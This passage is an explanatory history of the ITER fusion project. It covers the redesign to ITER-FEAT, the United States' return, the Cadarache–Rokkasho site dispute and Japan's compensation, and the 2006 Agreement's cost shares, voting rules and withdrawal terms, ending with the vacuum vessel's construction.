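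Later simulations showed that the original calculation was too pessimistic. *Gyrofluid/gyrokinetic (GF/GK) simulation differences*, which summarises a 2000 paper by Dimits, Bateman, Beer and colleagues, reports that the Texas model underestimated the temperature gradient for a given flow of heat by 20 to 33 per cent. Fusion power rises roughly with the square of temperature. If the gradient was a third too low, the correct one is 1.5 times as steep, and a plasma 1.5 times as hot would produce about 2.25 times the power. The summary still agrees with part of the warning. Turbulence limits how steeply the temperature can rise towards the centre, so the central temperature depends heavily on the temperature near the edge, which nobody could predict well. ITER might have ignited, but it might also have had a low Q, particularly at low density.

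In the design team's second defence of ITER, Shimomura and colleagues calculated that the machine could tolerate a wider range of errors in the predicted heat loss with 100 megawatts of external heating left on than it could at ignition. The American review panel of 1997, on which Dorland and Kotschenreuther were both due to serve, took a similar position. It had high confidence that ITER could study burning plasmas "under reduced conditions", but it did not go so far as to promise ignition.

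The Texas turbulence calculations probably did ITER some political damage, since television viewers heard about them and were reminded that the project cost American taxpayers $55 million a year. But neither Sensenbrenner's letter of June 1998 nor the final budget report mentions turbulence. Both are about money, the choice of technology and the role of Congress, so there is little evidence that the calculations led to the withdrawal.

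### A machine at half the price

The ITER Council ordered the cost of the machine halved before the United States left. When the Parties accepted the final design in 1998, they set up a working group to find out how far they could relax its technical objectives. The Council adopted the group's proposals in June and told the Director, Robert Aymar, to aim for about 50 per cent of that design's direct capital cost. Two years earlier, the other Parties had turned down an American proposal for a half-price machine. Unlike that machine, the new one would keep the superconducting magnets and the reactor technology.

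The working group also considered replacing ITER with several cheaper experiments, each devoted to one problem. It advised against this because self-heating, plasma control and the exhaust system affect one another, so researchers would have to study them together in one machine.

The largest saving came from dropping the requirement for ignition. The new target was a Q of at least 10. With 500 megawatts of fusion power, a Q of 10 means 50 megawatts of external heating, while the helium nuclei supply about 100. Because external heating supplies a third of the total, the plasma can lose heat faster than an ignited plasma and can therefore be smaller. In the designers' formula, given in ITER (2000), the time a plasma holds its heat rises almost with the square of the major radius, other things being equal.

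*Prediction of Performance in ITER-FEAT* (Matsumoto, Barabaschi and Murakami, 2001) explains how the team chose the new dimensions. A computer program was given a required Q, a burn time and limits on the magnets and the plasma. It started with a trial size for the ring, worked out the coils and plasma current that would fit, and adjusted the thickness of the plasma until the burn was long enough. Then it calculated Q and changed the major radius until Q came to about 10. The resulting radius was always around 6 metres. Cost hardly varied with the ring's proportions, because a slimmer ring needs more expensive magnets but a cheaper vessel and blanket. The team therefore detailed two versions, with radii of 6.20 and 6.45 metres, and compared them on other grounds, such as access for maintenance.

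The result was ITER-FEAT, which the remaining Parties approved in June 2000 and completed in July 2001. The table compares it with its predecessor, using figures from the IAEA and from Shimomura and colleagues.

| | 1998 design | 2001 design |
|---|---|---|
| Major radius | 8.1 m | 6.2 m |
| Fusion power | 1,500 MW | 500 MW |
| Performance target | Controlled ignition | Q of at least 10, ignition not ruled out |
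| Inductive burn | 1,000 s | 400 s |
| Direct capital cost, 1989 prices | $5.6 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Direct capital cost, 2000 prices | $7.8 billion | $3.8 billion |

Shimomura and colleagues wrote that the Parties were seeking "cost reduction at the expense of assured performance". Ignition remained possible in theory, but Matsumoto and colleagues found that, unless the operators raised the plasma current, ignition in the two trial versions would require high power, a density near the accepted limit and better confinement than expected.

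The new estimate also excluded management and engineering support, which would add $477 million at 1989 prices, and research during construction, which would add another $60 million to $80 million. Including these brings the total to about $4.6 billion in 2000 dollars, which is probably the basis of the "about $5 billion" that American officials soon began to quote.

### The return

The first moves in Congress came from the committee Sensenbrenner had chaired. Its new chairman, the Republican Sherwood Boehlert, put provisions into the House energy bill of 2001 that called for a plan for a domestic burning plasma experiment and allowed the energy secretary to propose joining an international one. On 1 November, Boehlert and the committee's senior Democrat, Ralph Hall, wrote to Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham, urging him to send a representative to the ITER negotiations. In the letter, quoted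 in AIP's *U.S. May Consider Rejoining ITER* (2002), they called the new proposal "a far cry from the original ITER program", which had collapsed because of its projected cost. They did not offer unqualified support, but they feared the chance to join as a partner would soon pass.

Abraham agreed in January 2002 to review whether the United States should rejoin ITER. He mentioned the cheaper design, progress towards a site and requests from other governments, but noted that a commitment might bind later administrations. In September 2002 the Energy Department's fusion advisory committee recommended that the country seek to join ITER, with a smaller American machine as the fallback. In December a committee of the National Research Council advised the United States to enter the negotiations.

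These reviews gave the administration scientific backing, but they don't fully explain the reversal. The department's advisory committee and the president's science advisers had also encouraged the United States to stay in ITER, or in some cheaper alternative, shortly before Congress forced it out. By 2002 the projected cost had halved, and the House Science Committee had a chairman who wanted to look at the project again. The influence of the lower cost is better documented than that of the chairman, since Boehlert and Hall themselves gave the cost as a reason.

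Abraham announced the decision at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory on 30 January 2003. His speech, excerpted in AIP's *Abraham Announces U.S. Will Rejoin ITER* (2003), presented it as an extension of President George W. Bush's energy policy. He said that energy demand would more than triple within the lifetime of a child born that day, mostly in the developing world, and that fusion could meet it without troublesome emissions or long-term waste. Fusion could also make hydrogen for cars, he said. He added that science had become a global effort that often required international cooperation, and he promised that ITER would not shrink the domestic programme. Rush Holt, a congressman and former assistant director of the laboratory, welcomed the decision but warned against paying for ITER out of domestic fusion money. Stacey had foreseen that danger in 1997, when he asked for a separate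 budget line.

Bush had approved joining the negotiations but had not yet committed the United States to building ITER. China had joined the talks shortly before Abraham spoke, and South Korea followed in June 2003. There were now seven participants, including Canada, which had earlier worked on the design as an associate of Euratom. Canada, Japan and the European Union had offered to host the machine.

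## How was the site dispute settled, and what did the seven members sign in 2006?

The first offer came from Canada in April 2001, while the team was still finishing the cheaper design. A group of Canadian industrialists and academics proposed Clarington, Ontario, near the Darlington nuclear power station. According to ITER's *28 June 2005*, this was the first time anyone had linked the project to a precise location. In 2002 Spain proposed Vandellòs, on the coast south of Tarragona, and Japan proposed Rokkasho, a village in the far north of its main island that already had a uranium enrichment plant. France's candidate was Cadarache, a research centre of its atomic energy commission north of Marseille, which experts had been studying as a possible site since the mid-1990s.

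The European Union had to choose between two candidate sites, and its research ministers voted unanimously for Cadarache on 26 November 2003. As compensation, Spain would host in Barcelona the agency supplying Europe's share of the machine. The Canadian group withdrew in December, leaving Cadarache and Rokkasho.

### Three against three

Ministers from the six remaining parties met in Reston, Virginia, shortly before Christmas 2003, and many expected a decision. China and Russia supported Cadarache, while the United States and South Korea supported Rokkasho. Each side tried to win over a government from the other, but ITER's anniversary account notes that even a four-to-two majority would not have been desirable. The project needed every party's contribution, so it could hardly begin by outvoting two of them.

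The ministers' *Joint Communique From the Ministerial Meeting for ITER* called the two sites "so excellent in fact that we need further evaluation". It also ordered a quick study of a "broader project approach to fusion power", meaning other research facilities alongside ITER. This gave the parties something to offer whichever side lost.

Rokkasho's main technical advantage was access by sea. Cadarache is about 100 kilometres from the port where ships would unload the largest components, but it already had Tore Supra, a large superconducting tokamak, with the workshops and staff to support it. The European Commission also argued, in a text reprinted in Times Higher Education's *ITER and fusion energy research* (2005), that France had established rules for licensing a new kind of nuclear facility and that a big city nearby would help to attract scientists. The experts also compared earthquake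 risk. None of these factors was decisive, and the host could pay to solve the transport problem. The 2006 Agreement makes the host responsible for adapting the roads and bridges from Marseille and for carrying the components to the site.

### The Iraq explanation

In Tokyo on 9 January 2004, the American energy secretary, Spencer Abraham, publicly backed the Japanese site, Rokkasho. He told Japanese business leaders that it was the superior site "from a technical standpoint" and was well placed to receive large components, according to *Abraham Endorses Japan as ITER Site* (Fusion Program Notes, 2004).

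Many people in France did not believe Abraham. France had opposed the invasion of Iraq the year before, and Japan had agreed to send soldiers there. Le Monde (2004) reported that some French leaders thought the United States wanted to punish their country. New Scientist (2004) mentioned another suspicion, that Washington wanted Japan's help with an expensive particle accelerator, the Linear Collider. American and Japanese officials rejected the Iraq explanation, but The New York Times (2004) noted that support for the two sites followed the divisions over the war. Hiroshi Hirabayashi, Japan's ambassador to France, replied in Le Monde that Abraham had given technical reasons, and asked whether Europe really wanted to build ITER without international cooperation.

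The evidence for the Iraq explanation is circumstantial. The pattern of support is suggestive, but there were only six parties, and two of them were backing their own sites. The denials are weak evidence against the explanation, since officials would have denied it even if it were true. The United States accepted Cadarache as soon as Japan did, which fits a wish to support Japan better than a wish to punish France, though American relations with France may also have improved by then. The war may well have influenced the American choice, but Abraham's argument about sea access had merit.

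### A threat and an offer

Abraham's speech angered the Europeans. The French prime minister, Jean-Pierre Raffarin, threatened to leave the project and build a machine without the others if they did not choose France. The threat became more official in November 2004, when Brussels suggested that Europe could build ITER with China and Russia. ITER's account describes this suggestion as "part threat, part actual prospect". Under the cost shares agreed the following year, those three would have covered 70 per cent of construction and would have had to fund the rest themselves or attract new partners.

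In September, Japan presented a written proposal on what the host and the losing candidate should each do. On 26 November, the European Union responded by offering its vision of a "privileged partnership" between the two. Negotiators agreed on the division of roles in Geneva on 5 May 2005, according to Agence Europe's *Japanese and Europeans move forward toward agreement* (2005). The resulting *Joint Paper* (2005) refers throughout to "the Host" and "the non-Host" without identifying them, so Japan could settle its compensation before it formally gave up Rokkasho.

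Japan gave up Rokkasho in Moscow on 28 June, shortly before a G8 summit that the two sides had treated as a deadline. The six parties signed a *Joint Declaration by the Representatives of the Parties to the ITER Negotiations* (2005), which placed ITER at Cadarache and identified Euratom as the host and Japan as the non-host. Yasuo Shimomura, who led ITER's international team, said in Physics Today's *Deal Puts ITER in Europe, Compensates Japan* (2005) that Japan had conceded because it "really wants to promote ITER" and further delay would have harmed the whole fusion programme.

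### What Japan received

Europe agreed to pay 50 per cent of the construction cost and the other five parties 10 per cent each. The Commission then estimated the cost at €4.57 billion in 2000 prices, which made Europe's share about €2.3 billion and each other party's €457 million. Max Planck Institute of Plasma Physics' *Site agreed on for the ITER international fusion device* (2005) explains how the European half was made up. The site would account for 20 per cent of the total cost, and France would pay half of that. The machine would account for the other 80 per cent, with Europe paying 30 per cent of the total and the other five parties 10 per cent each.

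Part of Japan's compensation was extra manufacturing work. The negotiators valued all of ITER's components and buildings at about $3.02 billion in January 1989 prices, using the unit of account from the design phase. Japan would pay for a tenth of that, or $302 million, and its industry would build that share. Europe promised to buy another $302 million worth from Japan as part of the European contribution. Japan would therefore build a fifth of ITER while paying for a tenth, and Europe would build 40 per cent while paying for half. Europe would also get 40 per cent of the staff posts and Japan 20 per cent.

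Europe also promised to support a Japanese candidate for director-general, to hold many of the Council's meetings in Japan, and to accept voting rules that would prevent Europe from dominating the Council. If the parties later built a demonstration power plant together, Europe would support building it in Japan. *Fifth Preparatory Meeting* (2005) records that on 7 November 2005 the negotiators unanimously accepted Japan's nominee for director-general, Kaname Ikeda, its ambassador to Croatia.

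The Broader Approach accounted for the rest. Europe and Japan would each spend €339 million on fusion projects in Japan, which Japan would choose from a list that the six parties' experts had drawn up in January 2004. The projects included work towards a facility for testing materials under neutron bombardment, a smaller "satellite" tokamak, a computer simulation centre, and a centre for taking part in ITER's experiments remotely. Europe's payment equalled about 7 per cent of ITER's estimated construction cost.

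These terms were generous to Japan, which had lost the bid for the site, and some Japanese scientists may have preferred them to hosting ITER. Physics Today reported that researchers in both Japan and France worried that hosting would take money from other sciences.

### India and the eleventh share

India joined at a negotiating meeting on the Korean island of Jeju on 6 December 2005, according to the *Twelfth ITER Negotiation Meeting* (2005) press release. If Europe had paid 50 per cent of the cost and the other six parties 10 per cent each, the contributions would have totalled 110 per cent. The negotiators therefore divided the cost into eleven parts, of which Europe took five (45.46 per cent) and every other party one (9.09 per cent).

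They kept the surplus as a reserve. If the director-general asked for more money and the Council agreed unanimously, the members would pay another tenth of the original estimate in the same proportions. The table is in millions of dollars at January 1989 values. It follows the negotiators' final report, which the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006) reproduces. The sums include management and research as well as components.

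| | First contribution | Share of reserve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euratom | 1,626 | 163 | 1,789 |
| Each other member | 325 | 33 | 358 |
| All seven | 3,578 | 358 | 3,935 |

Euratom's total of 1,789 is half of the original 3,578, and each other member's 358 is a tenth of it. If the reserve were used, everyone would pay what the Moscow declaration had set. India's contribution would reduce what the others paid only if the project never needed the reserve.

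### The terms of the Agreement

The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, created an international organisation headed by a Council of all the Members. Under Article 6, the Council must decide unanimously on the most important matters, including the choice of director-general, the total budget, changes to the cost shares and the admission of new Members. On most other questions the Members must try to reach consensus and, if they fail, take a weighted vote.

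The draft voting rules gave Euratom three votes during construction and every other Member one. A decision would take six of the nine votes, so Europe would need three allies to pass a proposal, and the other six Members could outvote it if they all agreed. During operation there would be 20 votes: six for Euratom, three each for Japan and the United States, and two each for the rest. A decision would take 11 votes from at least four Members, so Europe, Japan and the United States would still need a fourth Member despite having 12 votes between them. Europe has a veto on questions of safety and licensing, because the machine must comply with French law.

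Article 8 covers contributions but gives no sums of money. It refers to separate documents for the estimates and shares, which the Council can update unanimously. Members contribute components, seconded staff and cash, normally through a national body called a Domestic Agency. Euratom would pay 34 per cent of the cost of running the machine and later dismantling it, Japan and the United States 13 per cent each, and the other four members 10 per cent each.

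Under Article 7, the director-general serves a five-year term, renewable once, and neither the director-general nor the staff may take instructions from any government. The director-general must also ensure that components are good quality, but the Domestic Agencies that order most of them answer to their own governments.

Article 10 and its annex set out who owns inventions made during work on ITER and who can use them. Suppose a Korean company finds a better way to weld the reactor vessel while working on ITER. The company or its government can own the invention, but the owner must license it free of charge to the other Members for publicly funded fusion research. If an American company wants to use it in a commercial fusion plant, Korea must offer a licence on terms at least as good as those it gives anyone else. For uses outside fusion, the annex only encourages Members to make deals.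 Trade secrets that a company already had get more protection. The ITER Organization can use them free of charge to build and run the machine, but other Members get only a promise of "best efforts" to supply the technology for payment.

Article 20 restricts materials, equipment and technology from the project to peaceful purposes, and forbids Members to pass them to anyone for making nuclear weapons. The Commission explained that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not apply to ITER, which uses no fissionable material, but that some of the technology could have military uses. The article does not require a Member to break its own export controls.

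The Agreement lasts 35 years under Article 24, matching a plan of ten years for construction, twenty for operation and five for shutting the machine down. The Council can extend it by up to ten years in total.

The Agreement was designed to make leaving difficult. Under Article 26, no Member may withdraw in the first ten years, and Euratom may never withdraw. A Member that leaves still owes its full contribution to construction, and if it leaves during operation it must also pay towards dismantling. The United States had faced no such penalty when it withdrew in 1998. In 2014, a Senate subcommittee approved a bill ordering the United States to leave again. *Senate panel orders US withdrawal from ITER* (Kramer, 2014) quotes a Senate staffer's warning that this would require negotiations with the other Members and perhaps penalties, because the Agreement did not provide for withdrawal before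 2017. However, the Members cannot easily force anyone to pay, because Article 25 offers consultation and mediation for disputes, but arbitration only if both sides agree.

### One vessel, two manufacturers

The Members planned to supply more than 80 per cent of the resources for construction in kind. This let them spend most of the money at home and gave their industries experience of building a fusion machine. It also limited each Member's exposure to the others' mistakes. Congress had insisted on this limit in a 2005 law that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER—An International Nuclear Fusion Research and Development Facility* (2025), barred the United States from paying for cost overruns on components made in other countries.

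The negotiators divided the machine into about 90 packages. For each in-kind package, the ITER Organization sets the technical requirements and signs an arrangement with a Domestic Agency. The agency chooses and pays a manufacturer, while ITER staff monitor the work. If the agency cannot deliver and the two sides cannot agree on a recovery plan, the agency must pay the ITER Organization to have the component made.

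The vacuum vessel, the steel chamber around the plasma, is an example of this. It consists of nine wedge-shaped sectors, each more than 14 metres high and weighing 440 tonnes, built to tolerances of a few millimetres. In 2006 the negotiators assigned 80 per cent of the main vessel to Europe and 20 per cent to South Korea. India was to make the shielding inside the vessel's walls, and Russia and South Korea were to make its ports. South Korea began with two sectors and took over two of Europe's in 2016. It delivered its four between 2020 and November 2024, and Europe delivered the last of its five in 2026, 16 years after manufacturing began, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026).

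Many of the sectors did not meet specifications at first. A status list presented by Alain Becoulet of the ITER Organization shows that five of the nine needed repairs, four of them after reaching France. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported that by late July 2026 engineers had installed six of the nine sectors, with their magnets and thermal shields, and expected to install the last in mid-2027.

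A single manufacturer might have made the same errors. But before any factory had started work, the negotiators already expected shared manufacturing to add roughly $0.2 billion to ITER's cost. The 2001 design put the direct capital cost at $2.8 billion in 1989 prices, while the negotiators' figure of $3.02 billion included what they called "adjustments for split procurements".

Robert Iotti, who chaired the ITER Council, wrote in *ITER--Is it a model For International Scientific Cooperation?* that the director-general was responsible for everything in theory but could not control the Domestic Agencies, any of which could effectively block a decision. He called ITER "not really managed" and "a loose collaboration of competing interests". He still defended the model, blaming the delays and rising costs on conditions missing at the start, such as a complete design, a cost estimate based on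 industry's prices and someone in charge.

Better preparation could have supplied the design and the estimate. But the Agreement is largely why no one was in charge, because it made the director-general answerable for components that other people buy. On this point, Iotti's defence therefore amounts to conceding much of the criticism. The vessel is a better argument for in-kind construction. Because South Korea was already making sectors, it could take on two of Europe's, and Marc Lachaise, the director of Europe's agency, said his teams had built on lessons from the Koreans.

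Roberts had helped negotiate the Agreement for the United States. In 2007, before construction had tested any of its compromises, he predicted that later scientific projects could reuse the Agreement with only minor changes, since nobody would want to negotiate all the compromises again.

### From signature to the current schedule

The seven members signed the Agreement in Paris on 21 November 2006, along with an arrangement to apply it immediately as far as their own laws allowed. The Agreement entered into force on 24 October 2007.

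When the seven members signed the Agreement in 2006, CORDIS, the Commission's research news service, expected ITER to be operating in 2016 after ten years of construction costing about €5 billion (*ITER parties sign agreement*). Under the plan in force in 2026, deuterium experiments start in 2035 and full operation in 2039, three years before the Agreement's initial term expires. The European Court of Auditors now puts Europe's contribution alone at €25.8 billion, according to Feore (2026) in *Brussels bets on fusion power*, though inflation accounts for part of the difference.
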